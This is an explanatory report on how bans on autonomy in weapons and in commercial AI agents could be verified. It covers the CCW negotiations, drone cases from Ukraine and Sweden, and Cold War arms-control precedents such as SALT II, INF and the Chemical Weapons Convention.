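# Verifying limits on autonomy in weapons and commercial AI agents

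## What does it mean to ban autonomy and to verify the ban?

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person performing or approving each step. For more than a decade, governments have discussed whether to limit it in weapons. A newer debate is about commercial AI agents, which now send email, change files and spend money on their owners' behalf. In both cases, a promise to keep a human in charge is of little use unless someone can check it. Checking is difficult because a machine that waits for a human order can be physically identical to one that doesn't.

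### Autonomous weapons and AI agents

The weapons debate takes place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties gave the drafting work to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand. For example, a drone is autonomous if an officer sends it to look for tanks in a certain valley and it finds and strikes one without further human intervention.

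Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely operated one is uncrewed, and it may have the same airframe, camera and warhead. But a person at a distance watches the video feed and orders each attack.

The experts changed the wording when they adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, compares the versions. The components no longer have to form a functionally integrated whole, but only to operate together. The combination must be "capable of" all three steps, from identification to attack, with deadly results and no operator intervening. The chair of the talks said the first change does not alter the meaning. Sari doubts this and gives the example of a network in which one sensor spots a candidate target, another node confirms it and a third fires, with the roles shifting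 as circumstances change. It is then not always possible to settle in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon, and this makes it harder to draw up a list of such weapons.

The word "capable" matters just as much. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the September session that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function determines whether it falls under the definition, and that the experts had considered and rejected proposals to use those criteria. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a drone from the definition by calling it remotely operated. The chair also distinguished a category of targets, within which the system picks what to hit, from a specific group, such as one formation identified by the personnel planning the attack. A system that chooses targets within a category falls under the definition, though the same drone could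 presumably also be used against a specific group.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. A chatbot might draft a reply to an unhappy customer, while an agent assigned to settle the complaint looks up the order, writes to the customer and issues the refund. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, carries out the model's requests and applies permissions. An approval gate makes the system wait for a human's consent before it acts. For example, the agent prepares the refund, but no money moves until a clerk approves it. If the company removes the gate, the same agent issues the refund without asking. The clerk's consent corresponds roughly to the remote pilot's order to fire, though there is no agreed list of functions for agents like the "identify, select, engage" of the weapons talks.

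### What counts as verification

In arms control, verification means collecting and judging information to decide whether a party keeps its obligations. The information can come from satellites, data that the parties exchange or on-site inspectors, though not every treaty provides for inspectors. Computer scientists use the word differently, to mean proving that a program is correct.

Verification can be effective without being certain to catch every violation. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator who defended the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles before the US Senate in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side the benefit of it.

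This standard is more forgiving than it may sound, because it tolerates cheating that stays small. But it also limits how long detection can take. A state that wants to cheat with missiles has to build them, move them and train crews, so inspectors who visit every few months have a fair chance of noticing. A state that cheats by changing the software on drones it already owns may need far less time, so a detection method that would have been good enough for missiles could uncover the cheating too late.

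Nitze had only states and armies in mind. For commercial agents, the nearest equivalent would be whether a customer, auditor or regulator discovers unapproved conduct before the harm is large or irreversible. One refund that no clerk approved hardly matters, but the same fault in an agent that handles a hundred thousand accounts might matter a great deal within an hour.

### Four things a rule can forbid

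People who call for a ban on autonomy may want to forbid possessing a capability, developing it, using it in a certain way, or carrying out a particular act without human consent. A party can break one of these rules while keeping the others. Suppose an army owns a drone with a camera, a warhead, a radio link to a pilot, and recognition software that can take over the attack if the link fails. Suppose also that a company runs a purchasing agent that has access to the company's mail and bank account but needs approval for any payment above $500.

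If the rule forbids possession, the drone is in breach even in its crate, regardless of where it has flown. An inspector would have to learn what it could do, either by examining the processor and software or by cutting its radio link at a test range and observing its behavior. The purchasing agent's model can buy things with or without a clerk's consent, so a plain possession rule would put nearly every firm that runs an agent in breach. A narrower rule might forbid products that let the customer switch off the approval step. The evidence of compliance would then be a demonstration that the product has no such switch.

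A ban on development applies before there is a weapon to inspect. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting the development or use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Evidence of development is found in budgets, contracts, test flights and the images used to train recognition software. For a commercial AI agent, it would be in training runs, internal test results and product plans. Much of this work looks the same whether the team plans to keep a human in the loop or remove them, so the evidence is likely to concern intentions as much as objects.

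Rules on use restrict when and how a machine may be used, but not how it is built. The December draft includes limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system may undertake by itself. The ICRC also wants to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that limit, an autonomous weapon could strike a civilian bus that had carried troops for a day, even after the bus had returned to its route and become a civilian object again. Examining the drone would reveal little about whether such rules were followed, so an inspector needs the settings for a particular mission and a record of where the drone went and what it hit. The company's equivalent might be a rule that the agent may buy only office supplies from named vendors, which an auditor would check by comparing the history of the agent's settings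 with the list of purchases.

The last kind of rule applies to individual acts. It might forbid any strike without an order, or any payment above $500 without consent. The evidence has to show that a person agreed to the specific act before it happened. A drone with every autonomous function installed could comply with this rule for years. Each strike needs its own proof, because showing that a pilot ordered one doesn't show that a pilot ordered the next.

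The draft texts come close to such a rule but do not adopt it. The December version asks states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey took the corresponding paragraph of the final report to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised. On that reading, a human consents to the mission and may do so well before the weapon fires.

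### Where the weapons talks stand

Neither text bans autonomy as such. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, or whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. It also had a clause under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures.

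On 3 September, the day before adoption, the chair removed what had been paragraph 34, which covered manufacturing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, and Armenia regretted the lack of any reference to transfers. The remaining rules mostly concern use. The text therefore covers weapons according to what they can do, but whether a state has done anything wrong depends mostly on its conduct, and the armed forces concerned hold the records of that conduct.

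Under the December draft, each state would examine those records itself. It should review the legality of its own weapons and must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations. States may voluntarily share their review practices, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets. The draft has no clause on international inspection.

The September report appears to leave this unchanged. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, the chair summarized the report's contents as the definition, the application of humanitarian law with its prohibitions, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. The summary did not include verification. In the closing session Turkey said that each state would conduct the legal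 reviews according to its own obligations, and that nobody should read the report as requiring the sharing of source code or training data. The chair had also shortened one of the last paragraphs so that it would not interfere in internal matters.

The critics did not ask for inspectors either, which is perhaps more surprising. The additions that the ICRC called for in August concern the targets of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the September session, asked for a ban on systems that target people and for references to human rights law. But both organisations defended a requirement that the weapons be traceable and explainable. Traceability could help a later investigator, but a duty to keep records does not include a duty to show them to a rival.

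Russia's position would make outside checks even harder, because inspectors would have no common standard to apply. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate accepted that humans should control these weapons but said that each state should decide the forms and methods of control.

States are already developing and using systems that select targets and apply force without human intervention (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to advance to negotiations (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in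 a draft protocol. However, the CCW decides by consensus, so a handful of opponents can block what a large majority wants.

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States and others had opposed. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed the mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward, while campaigners saw the result as the lowest common denominator. States have two more years to draft the instrument and have not decided whether it will be legally binding. If they settle on voluntary guidelines, they could still exchange information about their practice, but they would take on no new obligations that inspectors could check.

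### Where the debate on agents stands

The best-known call for a ban on the software side is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses among paths, calls tools, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs its own new code, beyond constraints that people set in advance. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control, because an error that would only produce a bad sentence in a chatbot becomes an action in an agent, and each action affects the next. They grant that agents bring benefits, but think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

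The proposal targets development, as its title indicates, but its upper boundary is hard to define. Coding agents that write and run programs are already ordinary products, so the boundary depends almost entirely on whether the constraints around them hold, and the customer can often change those constraints. A rule against developing the top level would have to specify which constraints a developer must make permanent, or it would become a rule about use.

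There is no general ban on fully autonomous AI agents, and the closest laws cover particular decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases where other law allows it. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, developers must design those systems so that people can oversee them and step in. An agent could meet this requirement without anyone approving its actions. The Act does require something like approval for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although governments may waive this in policing and border control where it is disproportionate under the law.

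## Why is autonomy in a weapon so hard to inspect or count?

A ban on possessing autonomous weapons would need inspectors who could look at a drone and tell whether it waits for a human order. The standard argument that they could not comes from two supporters of a ban, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. Their 2013 paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considers a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets and needs a human only for the final "go" signal. Its owner could make it fully autonomous by changing a software setting. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no such option, and they expected states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive.

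Their argument has four premises:

1. The same vehicle, sensors and munition can serve as a remotely operated weapon or as an autonomous one.
2. The difference between the two is software, or a setting in the software.
3. The owner can change the software minutes after an inspection.
4. An inspection deep enough to settle the matter would expose secrets that no military will show.

If all four are true, nobody can verify in advance that a state has no autonomous weapons.

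Altmann (2024) repeated the argument eleven years later in *Verification Is Possible* and was more explicit about timing. Even if a state let inspectors read the control program and they found nothing wrong, the state could upload a version with autonomous attack soon after they left. Advance inspection therefore faces two obstacles. Secrecy keeps inspectors away from the code, and if a state does let them read it, their findings may be out of date within hours.

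Opponents of a ban have come to much the same view. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the government until 2021, and a chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". The finding suited the commission, which opposed a global prohibition, and Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used alleged unverifiability as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. But he has the opposite motive and agrees with the commission about inspections in advance. He proposes checking each attack afterwards, from sealed records. The commission didn't treat the problem as permanent, and it asked the US Departments of Defense and Energy to work on technology that could reassure other countries about a weapon without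 revealing sensitive details of its operation.

### Why more inspections do not help

The core of the argument can be put formally. Let H be a drone that waits for a human order and A the same drone with software that does not. Let r be everything that inspectors learn from all the visits, measurements and tests that a treaty allows. If the hardware is identical and the code is off limits, any given r is as likely for H as for A, so P(r | A) = P(r | H). Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the drone is autonomous, once the inspectors have finished:

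P(A | r) / P(H | r) = [P(r | A) / P(r | H)] × [P(A) / P(H)] = P(A) / P(H)

The odds of a violation are the same as before the first visit. Whatever rule inspectors use for making accusations, they will therefore accuse the same share of violators as of innocent parties. If they accept a 5 percent false alarm rate, they will catch 5 percent of violators, which is no better than choosing whom to accuse at random.

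Repeated inspections can make up for weak evidence, but not for evidence that has no bearing on the question. If each visit had a 10 percent chance of exposing a cheat, independently of the others, twenty visits would expose about 88 percent of cheats.

Inspectors also cannot count autonomous drones if the autonomous and non-autonomous versions give the same readings. If they counted 1,000 such drones at a base, any number from zero to 1,000 could be autonomous, and inspecting a random sample would not narrow the range. If a treaty allowed each side 50 autonomous drones, a count could confirm compliance only for a side that had no more than 50 drones of any sort.

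The algebra is simple, but it applies only if every permitted test comes out the same for A and H, and the dispute is over whether actual weapons meet that condition. Even one test that came out slightly differently would let inspectors accumulate evidence. Reading the code would be such a test, but it would show only what was installed at the time, so inspectors would have to come back more often than the owner could load new software.

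### Phalanx, Harpy and the drones in Ukraine

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that US Navy ships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Its crew can set it to automatic, and it then fires faster than a sailor could respond. Writing as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2020) uses it in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* as an example of autonomy that has alarmed few people in decades of service. The gun is the same in both modes, so an inspector who finds it in manual can't tell whether the crew will switch it to automatic later.

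On the other hand, the Navy makes no secret of the automatic mode, so there is no hidden capability to find. A treaty would only have to say whether and when a crew may use it. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such defences where humans are too slow to respond, if a person supervises them. They don't expect a narrow exemption to make verification much harder. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, argues that Phalanx is automatic, not autonomous, because it sits on a ship, fires at objects and repeats programmed actions within tight limits. He admits that this distinction leaves out a gray area and that autonomy is a continuum.

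The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that waits in the air for a target and then dives into it, fits the argument less well. It has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (*Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль*, 2026). Its makers built it to attack without an operator, so an inspector who recognises the model knows it is autonomous and can count it as such. Altmann wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons which search an area did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. He presumably meant more versatile weapons, because a weapon that looks for radars and picks one to attack seems to meet the Geneva definition.

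Some autonomous weapons are recognisable from the outside, but this doesn't help much against a state that wants to cheat. Such a state would put the autonomy into a drone that also has a remote pilot.

Ukraine's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 is roughly that type of drone. A pilot steers the small first-person-view drone using video from its camera, and an onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the computer had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew itself to the car.

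The Lupynis counts as a remotely operated weapon because a person picks the target, which its manufacturer, The Fourth Law, stresses as a safeguard. But its computer runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that software of this kind can navigate, choose a target or fly toward it autonomously. A prohibited version might differ from the permitted one only in whether the program or the pilot picks the target.

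Some of the difference is hardware. The guidance unit is a module that plugs into existing piloted drones, and more than a dozen major Ukrainian manufacturers are integrating the company's technology, according to UNITED24 Media. An inspector who opened the casing could find the module. But finding it would only show that the drone can steer itself to a target, and a treaty that allows remotely operated weapons would probably allow that. Letting the computer choose the target as well may not require another part. The computer is also unlikely to be conspicuous. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that the Russian systems run on boards such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

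A weapon can sometimes become autonomous without its owner uploading anything. Ukraine said that when its drones lost contact with their pilots during an attack on Russian aircraft, they relied on AI to locate the planes and hit them (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*). Such a drone is remotely operated until the link fails and more or less autonomous after that. The change takes seconds, and enemy jamming may trigger it. Even an inspector who knew all of this could not tell in advance whether the drone would become autonomous on a given flight.

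Until recently this was mainly a worry about the future. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found good progress on partial autonomy but considered fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, with human oversight still critical in decisions to attack. That assessment now looks dated. In July 2026 Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* described autonomous attack drones hitting Russian supply lines, and on 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska. In such reports, "autonomous" can mean that a drone finds its way without satellites, steers itself over the last few hundred metres, or picks the target, and someone watching from a street in Kyiv would have little chance of telling these apart.

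None of these cases settles whether militaries would refuse to show their code, but there are good reasons to think they would. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that inspections can reveal a weapon's vulnerabilities to a competitor. A rival who had the code for a recognition network like the one in the Lupynis could work out which vehicles it fails to recognise and disguise its own to match. Turkey insisted in September that the Geneva report requires nobody to share source code, which suggests that the resistance is real. But Lamberth and Scharre also note that states have accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear sites, so it is too strong to say that no military will ever agree. It is safer to say that militaries will refuse as long as an inspection reveals far more than the one fact it is meant to establish. Whether a narrower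 inspection of software could avoid this is a separate question.

The cases also show that the word "capable" in the September definition is ambiguous. It could cover any drone that its owner could make autonomous by uploading software. Inspectors would then find violations easily, but they would find them nearly everywhere, because a great many drones with a camera and a computer fit that description. If only the installed software counts, the rule prohibits the right thing, but inspectors can't see it. The argument about verification is about this narrower reading.

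### Missing receivers, visible tests and external features

Some observations might still distinguish the two versions. Ford imagines a weapon whose controls are sealed off from the outside world, so that no human could intervene even in principle. If it also has a seeker that looks for targets, it must choose them by itself. A missing radio receiver can therefore be strong evidence of autonomy, but only in a weapon with a seeker, because a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer doesn't need a receiver either.

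A working radio link does not prove that a person is controlling a weapon. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA reports that a pilot stood by with a continuous connection throughout and did nothing. An inspector who found the receiver, or even detected the live signal, could not have used either to distinguish the drone from a remotely operated one. Ford adds that a weapon might request permission to fire and wait for the answer, as the rules require, but receive that answer from another algorithm.

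The objection holds for weapons like the Harpy, and a treaty could usefully prohibit armed drones that have a seeker and no receiver. But a state could evade this ban just by installing a receiver. The objection does little to weaken the conclusion for drones that can operate either autonomously or under remote control.

Loading software onto a weapon takes minutes, but developers must first write and test it. Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily potent autonomous weapons to need extensive trials under full autonomous control, on a scale that would be difficult to conceal, particularly if a treaty made the trials illegal. Their argument is about development programmes, so it doesn't contradict the claim that a finished drone reveals nothing about its autonomy.

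Evidence from 2026 suggests that the trials can be quite small. The Fourth Law tests its drones every day, and the team NPR met had a fold-out table, a few trees for cover and an old car as the target. The team was testing terminal guidance, but a test of target selection could look much the same from a distance, because observers would see a drone fly toward a vehicle in both. The Swedish trial did involve target selection and needed one small aircraft. It was part of a three-day event for about twenty companies, which the Swedish defence minister joined, but the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its press release about the event, according to InternetUA.

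States can also test autonomous weapons in combat. Over 48 hours, Russia used about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight, according to the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whose account Kryzhanivska summarises. Luzghin believes that the attacks serve partly to calibrate AI guidance and that Russia assesses the results from footage civilians post online. The attacks are highly visible, but outsiders cannot easily tell which drones were used to test what.

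The objection still mostly holds for large systems. A few afternoons of testing in a field could hardly make a swarm of several hundred drones ready to find and attack a fleet. Such systems matter most if verification only has to catch militarily significant violations, which is Nitze's standard. Satellites and other intelligence could give some warning that a state is developing such a swarm. But they would not show how many autonomous drones the state has afterwards, or whether it has quietly changed the software on thousands of cheap drones, which can also be militarily significant in large numbers.

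Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating a weapon's observable features instead of its software. A treaty could limit size, weight, endurance, payload or warhead, which are easy to observe and hard to change. States that fear swarms of small drones designed to kill people could prohibit all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Some Cold War treaties took a similar approach to missiles.

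Such a rule would be verifiable because it applies whether or not a drone is autonomous. In the formal terms above, inspectors still can't distinguish A from H, but they no longer need to. An army would lose remotely operated drones that nobody objected to, and it could keep autonomous ones that the limits don't cover. A payload limit would reduce the damage an autonomous drone can do, but it would not put a human in charge of the attack. This substitute for checking autonomy may be good enough if the main worry is mass killing by small drones, but it is much less adequate if the worry is that machines choose whom to kill.

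They also consider rules about observable behaviour, such as how uncrewed naval vessels should act near other ships, regardless of which algorithm produces it. But they concede that an update could quickly change that behaviour, and that some uses of AI, such as in the command of nuclear forces, have no outward behaviour for a rival to observe.

### Banning all armed uncrewed vehicles

The most thorough rule of this type would ban every armed vehicle without a crew. Gubrud and Altmann thought in 2013 that such a ban would be straightforward to verify, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew and so look different from piloted ones. Altmann still considers it the best option for both security and verification. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons), and could also observe military exercises.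 If they found no weapons or places to carry them, the software's capabilities would not matter.

But Altmann thinks the ban came too late. By 2024 around 40 countries had armed drones and about 30 produced or developed their own, and he didn't expect them to give the weapons up. He hoped a ban on autonomous weapons alone might still be possible, because armed forces did not yet depend on them, but he warned that the opportunity could be gone in a few years.

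Drone purchases since then support his pessimism about the wider ban. In 2026 Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones, or about 3,300 euros each (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 14 November 2026). Not all of them carry weapons, but a country that relies on drones this heavily will not give up the armed ones during a war, and its neighbours will probably want their own.

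The technical case for the ban has also weakened, which Altmann does not discuss. His list of visible features suits large drones that carry missiles under their wings. A quadcopter carrying a kilogram of explosive has no bomb bay and may have no hard points, and without the charge it can be difficult to distinguish from a civilian camera drone. Inspectors could still recognise the larger aircraft, but for the small ones they would have to search for warheads and stockpiles, or for the workshops where soldiers attach warheads to drones.

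## How have earlier treaties dealt with features that inspectors could not see?

Cold War negotiators had a similar problem with missiles. A satellite could photograph a silo, but it couldn't show how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone, and the same model might carry one or six. The negotiators agreed instead to count whole models of missile, require visible changes to aircraft, measure radiation and keep accounts of scarce materials. In some cases, states adopted a ban without inspectors.

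### Counting every weapon of a type

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, capped long-range missiles and bombers and set a lower ceiling for missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Under the text in the U.S. State Department's *SALT II* (1979), once a party has flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counts as having them.

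Most of the burden fell on the Soviet Union, which had flight-tested four of its missile types, including the SS-19, both with one warhead and with several. An SS-19 that carried only one warhead therefore still counted toward the limit of 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles.

The rule works because an army is unlikely to rely on a multiple-warhead missile it has never flown, and the other side can watch the test flights. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists radar tracking of these flights among the checks the two powers used. The count may be too high, but it will be too low only if a state deploys something it hasn't tested.

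President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering SALT II, and the treaty never came into force (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). But later treaties kept its rule of judging a missile type by how it had been tested. Under START, a new missile type counts as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner has tested it (U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*). The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, applied the rule to range. When the US government accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, it concluded that all missiles of that type, and all launchers of the type used to test it, were illegal (Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018)).

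The equivalent rule for armed drones would count every drone of a model as autonomous once a state has shown one of them choosing and attacking a target by itself. All copies of the drone that picked out an armoured vehicle on the Swedish test range in January would count, including any that a pilot flies from start to finish. So would all copies of a Ukrainian drone that finds its own target after losing its signal. If the rule extended to guns, it would cover every Phalanx, even those that crews keep in manual mode.

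States want to keep many of these weapons, including remotely operated drones that still work under jamming and defences that can respond faster than a sailor. Overcounting also does more harm under a ban than under a ceiling. Suppose an army owns 10,000 drones of one model and has put autonomous software on 200. If all 10,000 counted as autonomous, the other 9,800 would use up part of the army's allowance under a ceiling, but the army would have to scrap them under a ban.

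It is also hard to define a "type". SALT II treated a long-range missile as a new type if it differed from tested ones in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload. Changing a missile that much is a major project, but a drone workshop can lengthen an airframe by 6 percent in an afternoon, and software tested on the old frame will probably run on the new one. Negotiators could define the type by its software instead, but inspectors can't see software. Tests of target selection are also hard to recognise from outside, so the rule would mainly catch states that advertise what their drones can do.

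Under SALT II, if a party had tested or deployed a pilotless winged vehicle to deliver weapons, all vehicles of that type counted as weapon carriers. An unarmed vehicle was classified as a cruise missile unless it looked different from one on the outside.

The INF Treaty was worded less carefully, which led to a long dispute. It defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight (U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). Russia's foreign ministry argued that American armed drones met this definition (Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*), and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov dated the breach to 1999, according to the American Society of International Law. The United States replied that "missile" meant a one-way system, whereas the Predator and Reaper return to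 base (Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*). Both governments knew what the drones could do but disagreed about how to classify them, which counting the drones could not have settled.

### Making the versions look different

SALT II could require a country to make two versions of the same airframe visibly different when the treaty limited only one of them. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers to refuel other aircraft. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it had to give them "functionally related observable differences", which were features that indicated the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission and that the other side could verify with satellites and similar means.

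The treaty required less for existing heavy bombers such as the B-52. A B-52 was not counted as a cruise-missile carrier if it could be distinguished externally from the B-52s that carried cruise missiles. The difference didn't have to affect what the aircraft could do, so it served only as a label. The treaty required even less for the Soviet Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft that the two sides simply agreed was not a heavy bomber in its existing form.

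The owner pays for the alterations and gives up some freedom to switch aircraft between roles. A functional difference is meant to limit that freedom, because a tanker that could quickly be turned back into a bomber would not reassure the other parties.

A functional difference would have to make a drone incapable of attacking alone. The manufacturer couldn't remove the camera, because the pilot needs it. It could leave out any computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but inspectors couldn't see that from outside, and the drone would lose the terminal guidance that armies want against jamming. A label would be easier, such as a painted stripe or a differently shaped tail on every remotely operated drone. But a label is only useful if the marked version is hard to convert. Turning an ordinary B-52 into a cruise-missile carrier takes equipment and workshop time, whereas loading new software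 onto a marked drone takes minutes and doesn't change the marking.

### Measuring the hidden feature

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. Both travelled on mobile launchers, and the SS-25 came in a sealed canister. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister could conceal an SS-20.

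Inspectors solved this by counting neutrons, which nuclear warheads emit and which pass through the canister wall. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team visited one base for each type of missile in the summer of 1989 and recorded how the two missiles' neutron patterns differed. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which then served as a benchmark. At later inspections, the team set up its detector outside each canister and compared the reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even if all the readings were in order, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

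The measurements revealed little beyond the fact in dispute. Inspectors did not have to see the warheads, and their hosts watched every measurement. Still, the Soviet Union made a considerable concession by letting American officers bring instruments to its nuclear missile bases. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes American inspectors later using neutron detectors in Russia for the opposite purpose, to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

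Neutron measurements were only one part of the system. The United States could monitor the exit of a Soviet missile factory around the clock for up to 13 years. Its inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, image the contents of canisters, and look inside a canister eight times a year.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the SS-20 case. The detector gave a physical measurement that trained people on both sides could check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens, and they don't think research into the inner workings of neural networks is mature enough to provide one.

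For a drone, inspectors need to answer only the narrower question of whether it waits for an order, but they lack the same measurement. Three warheads emit more neutrons than one whether or not anyone intends to launch the missile, but a target-selection program emits nothing while it is switched off. A detector might pick up the computer's heat or power use while the program is running, but a permitted program that steers toward a target chosen by a pilot would also produce heat.

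### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Chlorine has killed people in war, but it also purifies water, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, doesn't ban it outright. The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for purposes the convention does not prohibit, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student delegates, describes Schedule 1, the strictest category, as chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose.

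The condition about quantities makes the definition checkable even though inspectors can't examine a factory owner's intentions. They can ask, for example, why a small pesticide plant has several hundred tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and no customers for it.

Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends heavily on what states declare, so the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. As of 2025, no state had done so. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes. States have probably held back for political reasons, because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites a demand in return.

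Syria also shows that an incomplete declaration can go uncorrected for years. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and promised to hand over its stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, believes the declaration left out weapons, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. Inspectors got much better access after the Assad government fell. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff had visited 20 locations since March 2025 and that at least two could be sites Syria should have declared.

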